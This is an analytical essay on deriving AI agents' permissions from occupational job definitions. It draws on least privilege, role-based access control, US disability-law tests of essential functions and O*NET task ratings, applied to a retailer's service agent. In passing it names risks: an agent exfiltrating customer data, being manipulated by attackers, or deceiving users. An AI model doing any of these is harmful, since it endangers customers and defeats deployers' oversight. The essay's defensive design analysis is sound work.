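# Limiting AI agents by job role: deriving permissions and capability limits from occupational task definitions

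## What it would mean to limit an agent by its job

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by sending an email, querying a database or moving money. Organisations have begun to give agents work that used to belong to a person with a job title, and whoever deploys an agent has to decide what it may do and what it should be unable to do. One option is to limit the agent by its job, which means deriving those limits from a description of what the job consists of. Employers, courts and labour statisticians have written such descriptions for decades, and some of their methods separate the essential parts of a job from the incidental ones.

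Suppose an online retailer uses an agent for customer service, and the agent can read orders, issue refunds, send email and run code. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the agent finds the order, refunds the price and emails an apology. Limiting the agent by its job would mean allowing it only those of the four abilities that the job requires.

An agent doing a shop clerk's customer service job needs to read orders, since it can't help a customer with a kettle without finding the sale. That access could cover only this customer's orders or every order the shop has ever taken. The job also includes refunds, although a shop might well make a new clerk ask a supervisor above a certain sum. The agent also needs to send email, at least to the customer's address on file. Whether it should be able to run code is harder to decide. The agent might use it harmlessly to split a refund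 over three part-shipments, but it might also copy the whole customer table to an outside server. A human clerk's job description doesn't settle the question, because it neither requires programming nor forbids it.

### Agents, tools and permissions

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that work on computer systems for a user by repeatedly calling tools. A tool is a function that the model can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. At the retailer, the model reads the customer's message and writes a request to look up the order. Ordinary software runs the lookup and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then writes its next request, perhaps for a refund, and this repeats until the work is finished.

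The model reaches the order database only through ordinary software, which can reject its requests. A permission is a right, enforced outside the model, to perform an operation on a system or on data. If the agent's account at the payment system lacks permission to issue refunds, nothing the model writes will produce a refund through that account.

Some tools let an agent do far more than others. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, sorted 177,436 publicly available tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something. It also separates narrow tools, such as one that only transfers a cryptocurrency, from general-purpose ones, such as a web browser or a tool that runs arbitrary code. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of action tools in total use, estimated from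 downloads, rose from 27% to 65%, and general-purpose tools drove the rise. The hardest item on the retailer's list belongs to this growing category.

Whose permissions the agent uses also matters. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent gets its authority either by delegation from a user or through its own identity. An agent using the kettle customer's rights can see only that customer's orders, while an agent with its own staff account can see whatever the account allows. A job definition would be most useful in the second case. Microsoft's security guidance on agent identities warns that teams often can't tell which arrangement they have, and discover this only during an incident, when the logs record which tool the agent called but not whose authority it used.

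### Least privilege and roles

The principle of least privilege in computer security dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that granting fewer privileges reduces the damage from an accident or error, and leaves investigators fewer programs to check when somebody misuses a privilege.

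Their example is an airline whose agents are people. A reservation agent may make bookings, and may cancel them for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for the flights he handles. The airline might withhold that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it has to go to the right level of management. The limit follows from how the airline has divided responsibility, not from any doubt that the reservation agent could operate the printer.

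The word "job" in the 1975 definition is ambiguous, because it can mean a single piece of work or a position someone holds for years. *SkillScope* (2026) cites a later definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that refers to "assigned tasks", and points out that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. The difference hardly matters for ordinary software. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can decide its permissions in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has no such fixed purpose. If a user asks it to comment on one entry in a bug tracker, least privilege means write access to that comment box and nothing else, and nobody knows this until the request arrives. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes creating a new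 agent for each task and discarding it afterwards.

For people, organisations settled on something coarser. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, set out the scheme that most of the later literature builds on. Permissions attach to roles, a role being a job function or job title with some authority and responsibility, and people get permissions by belonging to roles. Formally there are users $U$, roles $R$ and permissions $P$, with one relation $UA \subseteq U \times R$ for who belongs to which role and another, $PA \subseteq P \times R$, for which permissions each role carries. A user opens a session $s$ and activates some of their roles, $roles(s)$. The session then holds

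$$\bigcup_{r \in roles(s)} \{\, p \mid (p,r) \in PA \,\}$$

that is, everything that any of the active roles carries. No permission belongs to a person directly. When the retailer moves a clerk from refunds to the warehouse, an administrator changes one membership and leaves the permissions alone, which is convenient because an organisation's functions change more slowly than its staff. A US standards body adopted a version of the scheme in 2004, according to NIST. Sandhu and colleagues even remark that a "user" could be an autonomous agent such as a robot, then set the idea aside for simplicity.

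What the scheme takes as given is $PA$. Sandhu and colleagues state outright that role-based access control cannot enforce least privilege, since a security officer can load a role with anything. Somebody has to decide what a service clerk needs, and that is the blank a job definition might fill. (Whether roles are the right unit for agents at all is in dispute: Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that firms accepted them only because they could not re-provision people for every task.)

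In practice, firms seem to grant more permissions than a job needs. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, which relies on the vendor's own data, found that 2.4 million users used 4% of their permissions over 90 days. The figure probably overstates the excess, because a permission unused for one quarter may be essential at year-end. Still, an agent that takes over a clerk's account also gets the unused permissions. Microsoft describes how roles then grow: a team gives an agent a broad read-only role, the work expands to fixing the problems the agent finds, and the team grants wider access than it meant to and moves on.

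### Permission and ability

The word "capability" is ambiguous in this area. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access some object. AI researchers usually use the word to mean what a model can do, such as write working code or speak Polish. It is safer to call the ticket a permission and to use "ability" for what the model itself knows or can do, whatever permissions it holds. A "capability limit" can be a limit on either.

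An agent's capabilities can easily differ from its permissions. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of Jane Doe, who is competent to head several departments but has the authority to head only one. Similarly, the retailer's model can write code even if the retailer doesn't let it run any, and it may have permission to issue refunds but be poor at spotting fraudulent claims. This gap is the main theme of the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), whose foreword reports that organisations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be authorised to do.

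A job definition could act on an agent in three places.

- **Permission scopes.** The retailer could let the agent refund up to a fixed sum, and read only the orders of the customer who wrote in.
- **Removal of abilities.** A developer could alter the model so that it no longer knows how to do something, for instance how to break into a database.
- **Audits.** A reviewer could compare the record of the agent's tool calls with the job and ask why a service agent opened the payroll file.

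Permission scopes are the firmest of these. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, and an attacker can search for the 1% of cases in which a 99% reliable safeguard fails. But permissions control which operations an agent can perform and do little to control content. An agent that may email customers can send a helpful message or a manipulative one, and Stein notes that even an agent with no action tools can deceive its user. This is the argument for limiting an agent's abilities as well. Audits happen after the event, and Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that they could replace prevention, because a clever attacker can erase the traces.

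### A floor where a ceiling is wanted

All of this assumes that a job definition contains the right information, but there is a serious reason to doubt that it does. People write job definitions to find out whether somebody can do the work. US disability law distinguishes the essential functions of a position, and government surveys mark some tasks as core or critical. Both describe what a worker must be able to do, whereas limiting an agent requires a statement of what it should be unable to do. For example, "must be able to issue refunds" doesn't indicate whether the agent should be able to program.

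A retailer doesn't need to know everything its service desk clerk can do. The clerk may be able to write Python, pick locks and forge the manager's signature, but is restrained by a contract, the criminal law, the wish for a good reference and a supervisor across the room. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed for such restraints in 1975, when they wrote that "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" might provide part of the protection. The World Economic Forum compares bringing in an agent to bringing in a new employee, but calls the comparison structural only, since agents lack clear legal status, moral responsibility and any stake in their reputation. Ignorance also offers less protection against an agent, because a current model can write a database query that extracts every customer's address, which most clerks could not do.

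An obvious fix is to make the minimum the job requires also the maximum the agent is allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that systems refuse access by default and grant it only for a reason. Under that rule, the agent would get the permissions that match the job's listed requirements and no others. This is a good start for permissions, and it would rule out the code tool because the job doesn't list programming.

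The lists leave out basic abilities that jobs require. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) observe that hiring focuses on what distinguishes candidates and assumes that all adults share the rest. They find the same bias in the skills taxonomy of O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. An agent held strictly to such a description will lack things it needs. The retailer would then face repeated under-grants (permissions withheld that the work requires), and would be tempted to fix them by granting broad access. Checking permissions one by one also misses the risks of combining them. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk, but together they let the agent do things that nobody approved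 as a whole.

The repair fails more completely for abilities, because there is no default of refusal. A model already has its abilities, and somebody has to choose which to remove. Prunty and colleagues give some reason to doubt that job definitions can guide that choice. They asked 410 employees in six occupational domains how much their work depended on basic cognitive capacities, such as memory and communication, and found that the activities relied on a shared core of these capacities. If service clerks and accountants rely on much the same capacities, we can't tell from the job which to remove. However, the study deliberately covered general capacities and left out specialist skills, so the result does not rule out removing specialist knowledge that a service clerk would never use.

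### Attempts to join the pieces

The question is pressing because least privilege for agents is becoming official advice. In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety. The resulting report lists ten principles for managing agents, and the first is least privilege. Under this principle, an agent should have only the capabilities that its current task and context require, those capabilities should change as the task does, and any extra access should need explicit authorisation. This is not yet enforceable regulation, and a deployer, like the retailer, still has to work out what the minimum is.

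Limiting an agent by its job draws on ideas from separate fields: access control from computer security, essential functions from employment law, and the removal of abilities from machine learning. O\*NET's *AI Impact Review* notes that research on AI and jobs has itself come mostly from labour economics and computer science, and less from industrial-organisational psychology, which has studied job requirements for a century.

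Researchers have connected agents to job data mostly for measurement. Stein maps tools to O\*NET to monitor what agents are doing and how high the stakes are. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) compares agent skills shared on the code-sharing site GitHub with 17,951 O\*NET task statements to see which work people are automating. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) uses 2,078 tasks from 209 job roles to generate scenarios of what could go wrong. Prunty and colleagues come closest to the floor-and-ceiling problem. They link a job's duties to a model's abilities, but their scores only indicate where a model is suited to the work and do not limit what it can do.

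A smaller group of works bases limits on something like a job. *From Skills to Talent* (2026) organises agents as a company and assigns some tools by role, so only a reviewer gets the code-review tool. *AgentFacts* (2025) describes an "employee agent" in finance that may read designated databases and write to draft report templates. Its permissions return to a baseline after it submits its report. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) proposes an Agentic Job Description with five parts: mission, workplace, scope, operational context and method of evaluation. The scope includes explicit no-go zones. For example, an agent that looks after factory equipment may stop a machine in an emergency, but may not restart it without authorisation or make the final payment for parts without a manager's approval. The paper's two cases are worked illustrations and don't measure whether an agent stays within its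 job description.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the most explicit procedure. The designer lists every process in the domain and the data each one must read or write. The designer then groups processes whose data largely overlap and defines one role per group, with access to all the data the group needs. If a check shows that any role touches data its processes don't need, the designer splits the roles more finely. Each role ends up with a job description (its processes) and a security clearance (its data). At the retailer, answering delivery questions and issuing refunds both need the order record, so they might fall into one role, and the agent would then hold refund access even while answering a question about a delivery date. Sterling prefers fine-grained roles partly because they limit the damage from a faulty step.

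Sterling's roles come from a domain model that an expert builds from scratch, and the agent's designer writes the Agentic Job Description. Neither uses O\*NET's task lists or the legal test for essential functions, so the people building the system still decide what the job requires.

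## How US disability law decides which job functions are essential

US courts sometimes have to settle disagreements between employers and workers about what a job consists of. Many of these disputes arise under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990, and judges applying it have sorted the duties of cashiers, jail officers and park groundskeepers into essential and marginal ones. Their test starts from the premise that an employer's description of a job may not match the work. Although the test wasn't designed for software, that premise would be useful to a retailer deploying an AI agent.

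The ADA distinguishes essential job functions from other functions to define whom it protects. Employers may not discriminate against a "qualified individual" on the basis of disability. The U.S. Code's *§ 12111. Definitions* defines a qualified individual as someone who can perform the essential functions of the position, with or without reasonable accommodation. Accommodation can mean new equipment, a modified schedule or a restructured job.

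Suppose a bookshop clerk can no longer lift boxes. If lifting is a marginal part of her job, the shop may have to give that task to a colleague, unless doing so would cause significant difficulty or expense. If lifting is essential and no equipment would let her do it, she isn't qualified, and the ADA doesn't require the shop to keep her in the job. Separating essential from marginal duties stops employers from excluding disabled applicants over trivial tasks, while still letting a publisher require that its proofreaders can read proofs.

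### The definition and the evidence

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the federal agency responsible for the ADA's employment rules. Its *Regulations to Implement the Equal Employment Provisions of the ADA* define essential functions as the fundamental duties of a position and exclude marginal ones. A position is one job at one employer. A service clerk in a two-person shop and one at a large online retailer share a title but hold different positions, so their essential functions may differ.

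A function may be essential because the position exists to perform it, or because the employer has few other people who could take it on. It may also be so specialised that the employer hired this person for the expertise. Any one of these reasons can be enough, and the regulations leave room for others. They then list seven kinds of evidence:

1. the employer's judgement about which functions are essential;
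2. a written job description, if the employer prepared it before advertising the job or interviewing for it;
3. the time the worker spends on the function;
4. the consequences of not requiring the worker to perform it;
5. the terms of a collective bargaining agreement, meaning a contract between the employer and a union;
6. the experience of people who held the job in the past;
7. the experience of people who now hold similar jobs.

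The EEOC's *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630*, the official guidance on the regulations, says to consider all relevant evidence and to give the listed kinds no more weight than unlisted ones. The job description and the employer's judgement can both be self-serving because both come from the employer. The timing condition on the description presumably stops an employer from writing a convenient one after a dispute begins. Evidence about time spent on a function and about other workers' experience is harder for the employer to shape.

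### Two steps

The guidance turns this into a two-step test. The first step is to ask whether the employer actually requires people in the position to perform the function. If an employer says typing is essential but has never required anyone in that position to type, this is evidence that typing isn't essential. The EEOC's *Technical assistance manual on the employment provisions (Title I)* gives a similar example about a receptionist, which also covers an employer who has "never or seldom" required the typing.

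Employers have more freedom to set performance standards. An employer that requires its typists to type 75 accurate words a minute doesn't have to explain why 65 wouldn't be enough, and a hotel can require its staff to clean 16 rooms a day rather than 10. But the employer must show that it imposes the standard "in fact, and not simply on paper".

If the employer does require the function, the second step is to ask whether removing it would fundamentally alter the position. For example, someone hired only to proofread would have no job left without proofreading. A duty that would be marginal in a bigger team can also become essential when few people share a large volume of work, because each of them has to do many things. The EEOC notes that the same can happen in a large workforce if the work arrives in peaks.

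The time a worker spends on a function is evidence of whether it is essential. If a worker spends most of the day at a cash register, operating it is probably an essential function. But a rare duty can also be essential. A firefighter may only rarely need to carry an unconscious person out of a fire, but the consequences of employing one who couldn't do it would be serious. Typing is probably not essential for a receptionist who seldom does it, because a letter can wait until somebody else can type it.

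### Rare duties and shared duties in court

The federal appeals courts, each covering a group of states, apply this test to much less clear-cut facts. Two decisions from the same court appear to conflict.

Katrina Bagwell, the plaintiff in the Eleventh Circuit case *Bagwell v. Morgan County Commission* (2017), worked as a groundskeeper in an Alabama park and had a leg impairment that limited her walking and standing. She argued that in practice the job was mostly cleaning bathrooms and removing rubbish, and had far fewer essential functions than the county's written description listed. The county conceded that groundskeepers rarely performed some of the listed duties. The judges still held that every listed duty was essential, giving "substantial weight" to the employer's judgement. They reasoned that the position existed to maintain the park, so the job could include any work this required,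 even if the description did not list it.

Timethia Brown did better five years later. She was a customer service representative at a contract packing and manufacturing company in Florida, and a complication of pregnancy meant that she had to spit into a cup regularly to avoid vomiting. The company banned the cup from its production area, where she spent at most 20% of her time, and she lost her job. A jury found for her. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Brown v. Advanced Concept Innovations, LLC* (2022), the judges upheld the verdict because jurors could reasonably find that working in the production area was not essential. The description of her job didn't list it among the essential duties, and her team had a "buddy system" for sharing the production-area work. (Brown sued under Florida law, which the court analyses in the same way as the ADA.)

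Rarely performed duties were therefore essential for a groundskeeper, while a duty that took up to a fifth of a service representative's time was not. The rulings conflict less than they appear to, partly because the appeals judges in Brown's case asked only whether a reasonable jury could have reached its verdict. Another jury might have decided differently. Bagwell's case never reached a jury because the trial judge saw no factual dispute for one to resolve. The rare duties probably didn't decide her case, since she and the county agreed that her worst difficulties came from the regular ones. She could tolerate walking and standing for only a third of the day, and the job required crossing the park daily. The court marked both opinions as not for publication, so neither binds later judges.

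The Seventh Circuit's *Tate v. Dart* (2022) is the fullest treatment of a rarely performed duty. Larry Tate, a sergeant at the jail in Cook County, Illinois, had a back injury, and his medical restrictions required him to avoid situations with a significant chance of violence. The sheriff's office had let him work in a unit where violence was unlikely. When he sought promotion to lieutenant, the office refused to make the same arrangement, saying that every lieutenant must be able to respond physically to violent emergencies.

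Tate had good evidence from lieutenants, who told the court that the job becomes less physical with rank and that some assignments, such as the records office, hardly ever involve force. One lieutenant had never needed to use force in her assignments in the records office and external operations. But the written job description included controlling disruptive behaviour by force where appropriate, and the jail had counted 114 incidents in two years in which lieutenants had to use force. That is about one a week across the whole department, so an individual lieutenant might go years without one.

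The judges considered all seven kinds of evidence and ruled against Tate because nobody could predict when or where in the jail an emergency would occur, and a lieutenant couldn't step aside and call for somebody else. They conceded that his argument would have been stronger if the inquiry were about probabilities.

The court contrasted his case with two in which a colleague could step in. In one, a member of a highway bridge crew was afraid of heights. The crew already divided its work by ability (one member couldn't weld, so others did the welding), and a jury could have found that not everyone had to work more than 25 feet up. In the other, a bus company's street supervisor had no licence to drive a bus. Supervisors occasionally had to drive, but a replacement driver could usually arrive within ten minutes, and the wait would not harm the passengers. For a rare duty, then, it is useful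 to know whether someone else could perform it in time.

### When versatility is the function

In the most recent of these decisions, *Bowles v. SSRG II, LLC* (December 2025), the Sixth Circuit applied the broadest idea of a function. Tawna Bowles, who had arthritis in her knees, applied to work at a Chicken Salad Chick restaurant in Kentucky and asked to sit for five minutes after every ten minutes of standing. She understood the job to be running the cash register. The judges found that the restaurant had no such job, only the position of "cashier/service-team member", whose holder also carried food to tables, restocked drinks, cleared up spills and cleaned the bathrooms.

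The judges wrote that little can be learned from a job title alone, and that the record showed "versatility and mobility were essential functions". Any of the tasks could come up at any moment, and for a third of her shift Bowles would have been unable to respond to most of them, leaving her colleagues to cover for her. The court distinguished earlier cases in which a shop worker had asked for a stool at the register and a phone salesman for a chair, because moving around was not an essential part of those jobs. Bowles's request was also unusually rigid, since she had not asked merely to sit at the register and stand up when needed. The decision therefore doesn't mean that every restaurant cashier must stand all day.

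Still, versatility is an odd thing to call a function, because it describes how duties arrive, unpredictably and in any order. With a specific duty, such as carrying a tray, one can ask whether a waiter ever does it and who else could. But once a court treats versatility as essential, a worker can't easily argue that any single duty on the list is marginal. The groundskeeper faced the same difficulty when the court allowed her job to include whatever the park needed.

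### How far courts trust the employer

Most disputes over whether a job function is essential depend on how much weight a judge gives to the employer's view. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires courts to consider that view and to treat a job description as evidence, but it does not say how much weight to give either. *Designing a Flexible World for the Many*, a law journal note, finds that some courts look narrowly at the employer's judgement, while others also examine the wider employment relationship. It argues that this split undermines the ADA's protection and proposes that Congress amend the definition to specify which approach courts should use.

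Writing for SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, the lawyer Maria Greco Danaher concluded from Bagwell's case that the employer's view of a job carries the most weight. The Seventh Circuit, however, called that view important but not necessarily decisive. In Tate's case, it criticised the trial judge for deferring too much to the employer, although it reached the same result as the judge.

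It is reasonable to give weight to the employer's judgment about which functions are essential. The employer runs the business and bears the consequences if a duty goes undone. It may also know about demands that haven't arisen yet, so a record of the past year's work can mislead, and colleagues have to take on whatever one worker is excused from. But if an employer could make a duty essential by writing it down, it would never have to restructure a job. The Eleventh Circuit made this point in Brown's case, reasoning that if a duty were essential merely because the job had originally included it, job restructuring could never be a reasonable accommodation, even though the ADA lists it as one.

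Courts seem to have better reason to defer to employers on performance standards than on which duties a job involves. How fast a typist should type is a business judgement, but a court can check whether the typist types at all. The EEOC's guidance roughly follows this distinction.

### A pilot without permission to land

Australian law uses a similar test. An employer could dismiss someone because of age if the reason was based on the "inherent requirements of the particular position". In *Qantas Airways Limited v Christie* (1998), the High Court of Australia had to decide what that phrase meant for an airline captain. John Christie flew Boeing 747s on international routes until Qantas ended his employment on his sixtieth birthday. Many countries refused entry to aircraft commanded by anyone aged 60 or over, so the only international destinations he could still fly to as captain were New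 Zealand, Bali and possibly Fiji.

Justice Gaudron's practical method was to ask whether the position would be essentially the same without the requirement, which is close to the second step of the American test. She added that an employer can't create an inherent requirement by stipulating something the work doesn't need. Christie's contract obliged him to fly anywhere in the world, but she didn't count that as inherent because, in practice, the roster only required him to fly to enough destinations to make up his hours. She would have sent the case back to determine whether he still could. The majority ruled for Qantas outright.

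Christie's case is unusual because nobody in the High Court of Australia doubted that he could fly the aircraft. The trial judge had already rejected Qantas's arguments about older pilots' health and fitness. Christie lacked permission to enter other countries' airspace. Justice McHugh explained this by distinguishing the position from the work. Being born an American citizen is an inherent requirement of the position of US President, he reasoned, but a foreigner could do the President's daily tasks. The same distinction arose the following year in the court's *X v. Commonwealth* (1999), after a human rights commissioner had treated a soldier's deployability as an incident of his employment and not as an inherent requirement of the job. A position can therefore require permissions that a list of tasks wouldn't reveal, and a person without those permissions can still be fully able to do the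 tasks.

### Refunds and code at the online retailer

The online retailer could apply the US test for essential functions to each tool it is considering for its service agent, using the work its human clerks do as evidence of what the job involves.

The first step for refunds is to find out whether clerks actually issue them. A job description might say that clerks "resolve complaints and process refunds" when in practice a supervisor approves and pays every one. In that case the agent should not have the permission. If clerks do issue refunds and spend much of the day on them, the second step is to imagine the position without that task. A clerk could apologise for the cracked kettle but would have to send the customer to somebody else for the money. If the service desk exists mainly to handle complaints about damaged goods, removing refunds would fundamentally alter the position, and the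 agent should have the permission. If a separate returns team pays within the hour, refunds look more like the bus supervisor's occasional driving, and the agent could do without the permission.

The retailer sets the refund limit, just as employers, not the EEOC, set typing speeds, but the test gives the retailer a starting point. If clerks pass every refund above a certain sum to a supervisor, the retailer doesn't actually require them to issue larger refunds, and the agent's permission can stop at the same sum.

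Running code fails at the first step because the retailer has never asked a service clerk to run a program, in the same way that typing failed because nobody did it. The agent could split a refund over three part-shipments just as well with a tool that only does arithmetic. The law distinguishes a function from the way a worker performs it. The EEOC's *Part 1630* describes accommodations partly as changes to the "manner or circumstances" in which people customarily perform a position. Splitting the refund is part of the function, and running code is only one way to do it.

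The same example shows that studying how people do a job can miss tools an agent needs. A clerk might split the refund in her head, so a study of her work would record no tool, but an agent that makes arithmetic mistakes needs a calculator. The calculator would resemble an accommodation, an aid that this worker needs and the others don't. The retailer should therefore apply the test to functions first, then choose the narrowest tool that lets the agent perform each one.

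The courts' treatment of rare duties also works well for agent permissions. Suppose the kettle turns out to be a fire hazard and the retailer has to email everyone who bought one. This may happen only once in five years, but rarity alone doesn't show that the agent can do without permission to send mass email. The agent probably can do without it, because a manager could send the message within the hour. Freezing a customer's account while a thief is placing orders on it may be just as rare, but waiting an hour could defeat the purpose, so the retailer has a much better reason to give the agent that permission.

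### Where the analogy breaks down

However, courts ask what would happen if a worker could not perform a function, and they have little reason to ask what harm the worker's ability to perform it might cause. A firefighter's ability to carry an unconscious adult endangers no one between fires, but an agent with permission to freeze accounts could freeze the wrong ones at any time, by mistake or because an attacker has manipulated it. The retailer would therefore have to go beyond the regulations and ask, for each rarely needed permission, what could go wrong while the agent holds it but doesn't need it.

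Job descriptions are also riskier to rely on when setting an agent's permissions than when deciding a court case. An employer defending an ADA claim gains from a long list of essential functions, because each one is another duty that the worker must be able to perform. After Brown's victory, Workforce Bulletin's *Accurate Job Descriptions Remain Critical for ADA Compliance* said that the decision arguably departed from earlier ones, and urged employers to identify all essential functions in their descriptions and expressly call them duties. That is sensible advice for avoiding lawsuits, but if the retailer converts the resulting document into permissions line by line, it will give the agent access that its daily work doesn't need.

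Decisions that treat versatility as an essential function would do even more damage if applied to agents, because being ready for anything doesn't correspond to any particular permission. A retailer that described its agent's function as "whatever customer service requires" could justify giving it the code tool, the full customer table and much else, just as the county could justify any task that the park might need.

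In court, the worker has a reason to challenge the employer's list of essential functions. Tate's lawyers found lieutenants who never used force, and Bowles's argued that a cashier is a cashier. Workers often lose, but their challenges produce evidence about how people really do the job. An agent won't object to having too many permissions, and the team that deploys it usually wants it to succeed at as many requests as possible, so deferring to the employer makes little sense here. If the retailer follows Saltzer and Schroeder and refuses access by default, whoever wants a permission for the agent should have to show that the work requires it.

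Courts mostly take the employer's way of organising work as given and ask what it requires of one position. Chief Justice Brennan described this approach in Christie's case, with an exception for discriminatory arrangements. But a retailer deploying agents chooses how to organise the work at the same time as it sets their permissions. It can start another copy of the agent at any time, so a staff shortage never has to force one agent to do everything. One agent could answer delivery questions and another could issue refunds, so neither would need the other's access.

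But human staff, who may be few, still approve the larger refunds. If the only supervisor goes on leave, approving large refunds could become essential to the agent's position under the regulations' reasoning, even though the agent would be no better at spotting fraud than before.

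## How government job surveys mark core and critical tasks

US government agencies describe the work of whole occupations, which are groups of similar jobs across many employers. They do this in advance, whereas a court decides what one position involves only after someone sues. These descriptions don't show what the online retailer's own service clerks do, but the retailer could use them as a starting point because they already separate central tasks from minor ones. The O\*NET database labels tasks "core" or "supplemental" according to ratings from people who know the work. For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey*, employers list the tasks that are "critical" to a job.

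### Where O\*NET gets its tasks

A task statement describes a work activity in one sentence and belongs to a single occupation. The August 2026 release of O\*NET's *Task Statements* has 18,838 of them, up from 18,796 in an earlier release. O\*NET's staff draft the list for each occupation from descriptions of the work that they collect from the internet. They then send the list to people in the occupation, who mark each task as relevant or not and rate the relevant ones for frequency and importance. Respondents can also write in missing tasks, which staff draw on when they next revise the list.

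O\*NET usually finds respondents by sampling workplaces. A contractor phones each one and asks a contact there to list the employees in the occupation. Software picks names at random, and the contact hands out the questionnaires, each with $10 in cash. Besides the task list, every worker gets one of three general questionnaires, on knowledge, work activities or work setting. O\*NET considers an occupation complete once it has 15 usable responses to each general questionnaire, so at least 45 people normally rate the tasks.

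For occupations too small or too scattered for the worker survey, O\*NET recruits experts from sources such as professional associations' membership lists. An expert needs five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, including at least a year in the occupation, and some contact with the work in the past six months. The target is 20 experts per occupation. O\*NET had completed 553 occupations this way by the end of 2022, and has since relied on experts more because fewer employers and workers answer the survey.

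### The threshold for a core task

Let $r$ be the share of respondents who find a task relevant, and $m$ its mean importance on a five-point scale. O\*NET calls the task core if

$$r \ge 67\% \quad \text{and} \quad m \ge 3.0$$

and supplemental if it fails either condition. With invented ratings for a few customer service tasks, the labels would come out like this:

| Task | Relevance | Mean importance | Label |
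|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about orders | 95% | 4.4 | Core |
| Issue refunds | 67% | 3.0 | Core |
| Freeze an account during a suspected theft | 60% | 5.0 | Supplemental |
| Correct misspelled addresses | 90% | 2.8 | Supplemental |

A task can count as core even if up to a third of respondents say it is not part of their work. If an occupation had 20 core tasks, each relevant to 70% of respondents, the average respondent would consider only 14 of them relevant. A retailer that granted its agent permissions for all 20 would therefore give it a broader job than the typical worker has.

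Freezing accounts fails for the opposite reason. Everyone who does it gives it the highest possible rating, but too few workers do it. The relevance threshold is based on how many workers do a task, which is useful for describing an occupation but much less useful for describing a particular position. If the retailer's clerks are among the 60% who freeze accounts, the task may well be an essential function of their position, as disability law uses the term. O\*NET also collects data on how often workers do a task, but frequency does not affect the label.

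Respondents rate how important a task is to the occupation, not how much damage someone could do with the access it requires. Exporting the customer list for a mailing might get a lower rating (2.1) than answering questions about orders (4.4), even though a misused export could expose every customer's address and a wrong answer about an order might do little harm. The retailer would need to assess that harm separately, because no combination of relevance, importance and frequency measures it.

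### How much the raters agree

The thresholds are exact but the ratings are estimates. O\*NET's *Task Ratings* file gives each rating's sample size, standard error and 95% confidence interval, along with a warning flag if the estimate is too imprecise. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, the interval around a share $r$ extends about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

in each direction. At the 67% threshold that is 14 percentage points with 45 respondents and 21 points with 20. A task that just qualifies as core could therefore be relevant to barely half of the occupation, or to four-fifths of it. Importance is uncertain too. On the five-point scales in its general questionnaires, O\*NET found a typical margin of 0.6 points either way for samples of 15 to 25 workers. A task that 20 experts rate at 3.3 could easily belong on the other side of the line.

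A precise average can also hide disagreement. Suppose 45 people rate a task, and 22 choose 1 while 23 choose 5. The mean is about 3.0, which is enough for a core task, even though nobody rated the task as moderately important. The margin of error is still only about 0.6.

O\*NET's statisticians considered this problem in 2005, since many users care about agreement between raters. One candidate was kappa, a standard measure of how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

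$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. With five equally likely answers, $p_e$ is 0.2, so raters who agree 40% of the time score 0.25. The programme decided to offer the standard deviation, which shows how widely the answers spread. Someone with only the ratings file can roughly estimate the standard deviation by multiplying the standard error by the square root of the sample size.

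O\*NET cites earlier research that 15 to 30 workers are typically enough for reliable ratings of an occupation. Another sample of that size would probably produce a similar average, but that doesn't show that the workers have similar jobs. Averaging helps when raters disagree because some of them misread the scale, but if a bank clerk and a kettle shop clerk disagree because they do different work, the average may describe neither job.

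The retailer can't tell from the published data which it is. O\*NET releases no estimates for subgroups, partly because the samples are so small. It also says that its estimates are meant to distinguish occupations and may not capture all the subtle differences between jobs in different industries. The database covers more than 57,000 jobs with just over 900 occupations, or roughly 60 jobs per occupation (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026, *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*).

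The results also depend on who responds. From 2020 to 2022, 39% of eligible workplaces took part and 48% of the workers selected within them responded, a combined response rate of less than a fifth. Statisticians weight the answers to correct for differences in, for example, industry and workplace size, but they can't correct for differences they haven't recorded, such as busy clerks being less likely to respond. O\*NET also samples mainly from industries where an occupation is common, and accepts coverage of only half its workers, because contacting workplaces unlikely to employ them, such as hospitals for bricklayers, is inefficient. In a test on 18 occupations, O\*NET found no systematic difference between estimates at 50% and 80% coverage.

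Some O\*NET tasks have no valid importance score. When *Who Delegates to AI?* matched agent skills to O\*NET's tasks, it dropped 846 task statements for this reason, including every task in 26 occupations.

### Critical tasks in the Occupational Requirements Survey

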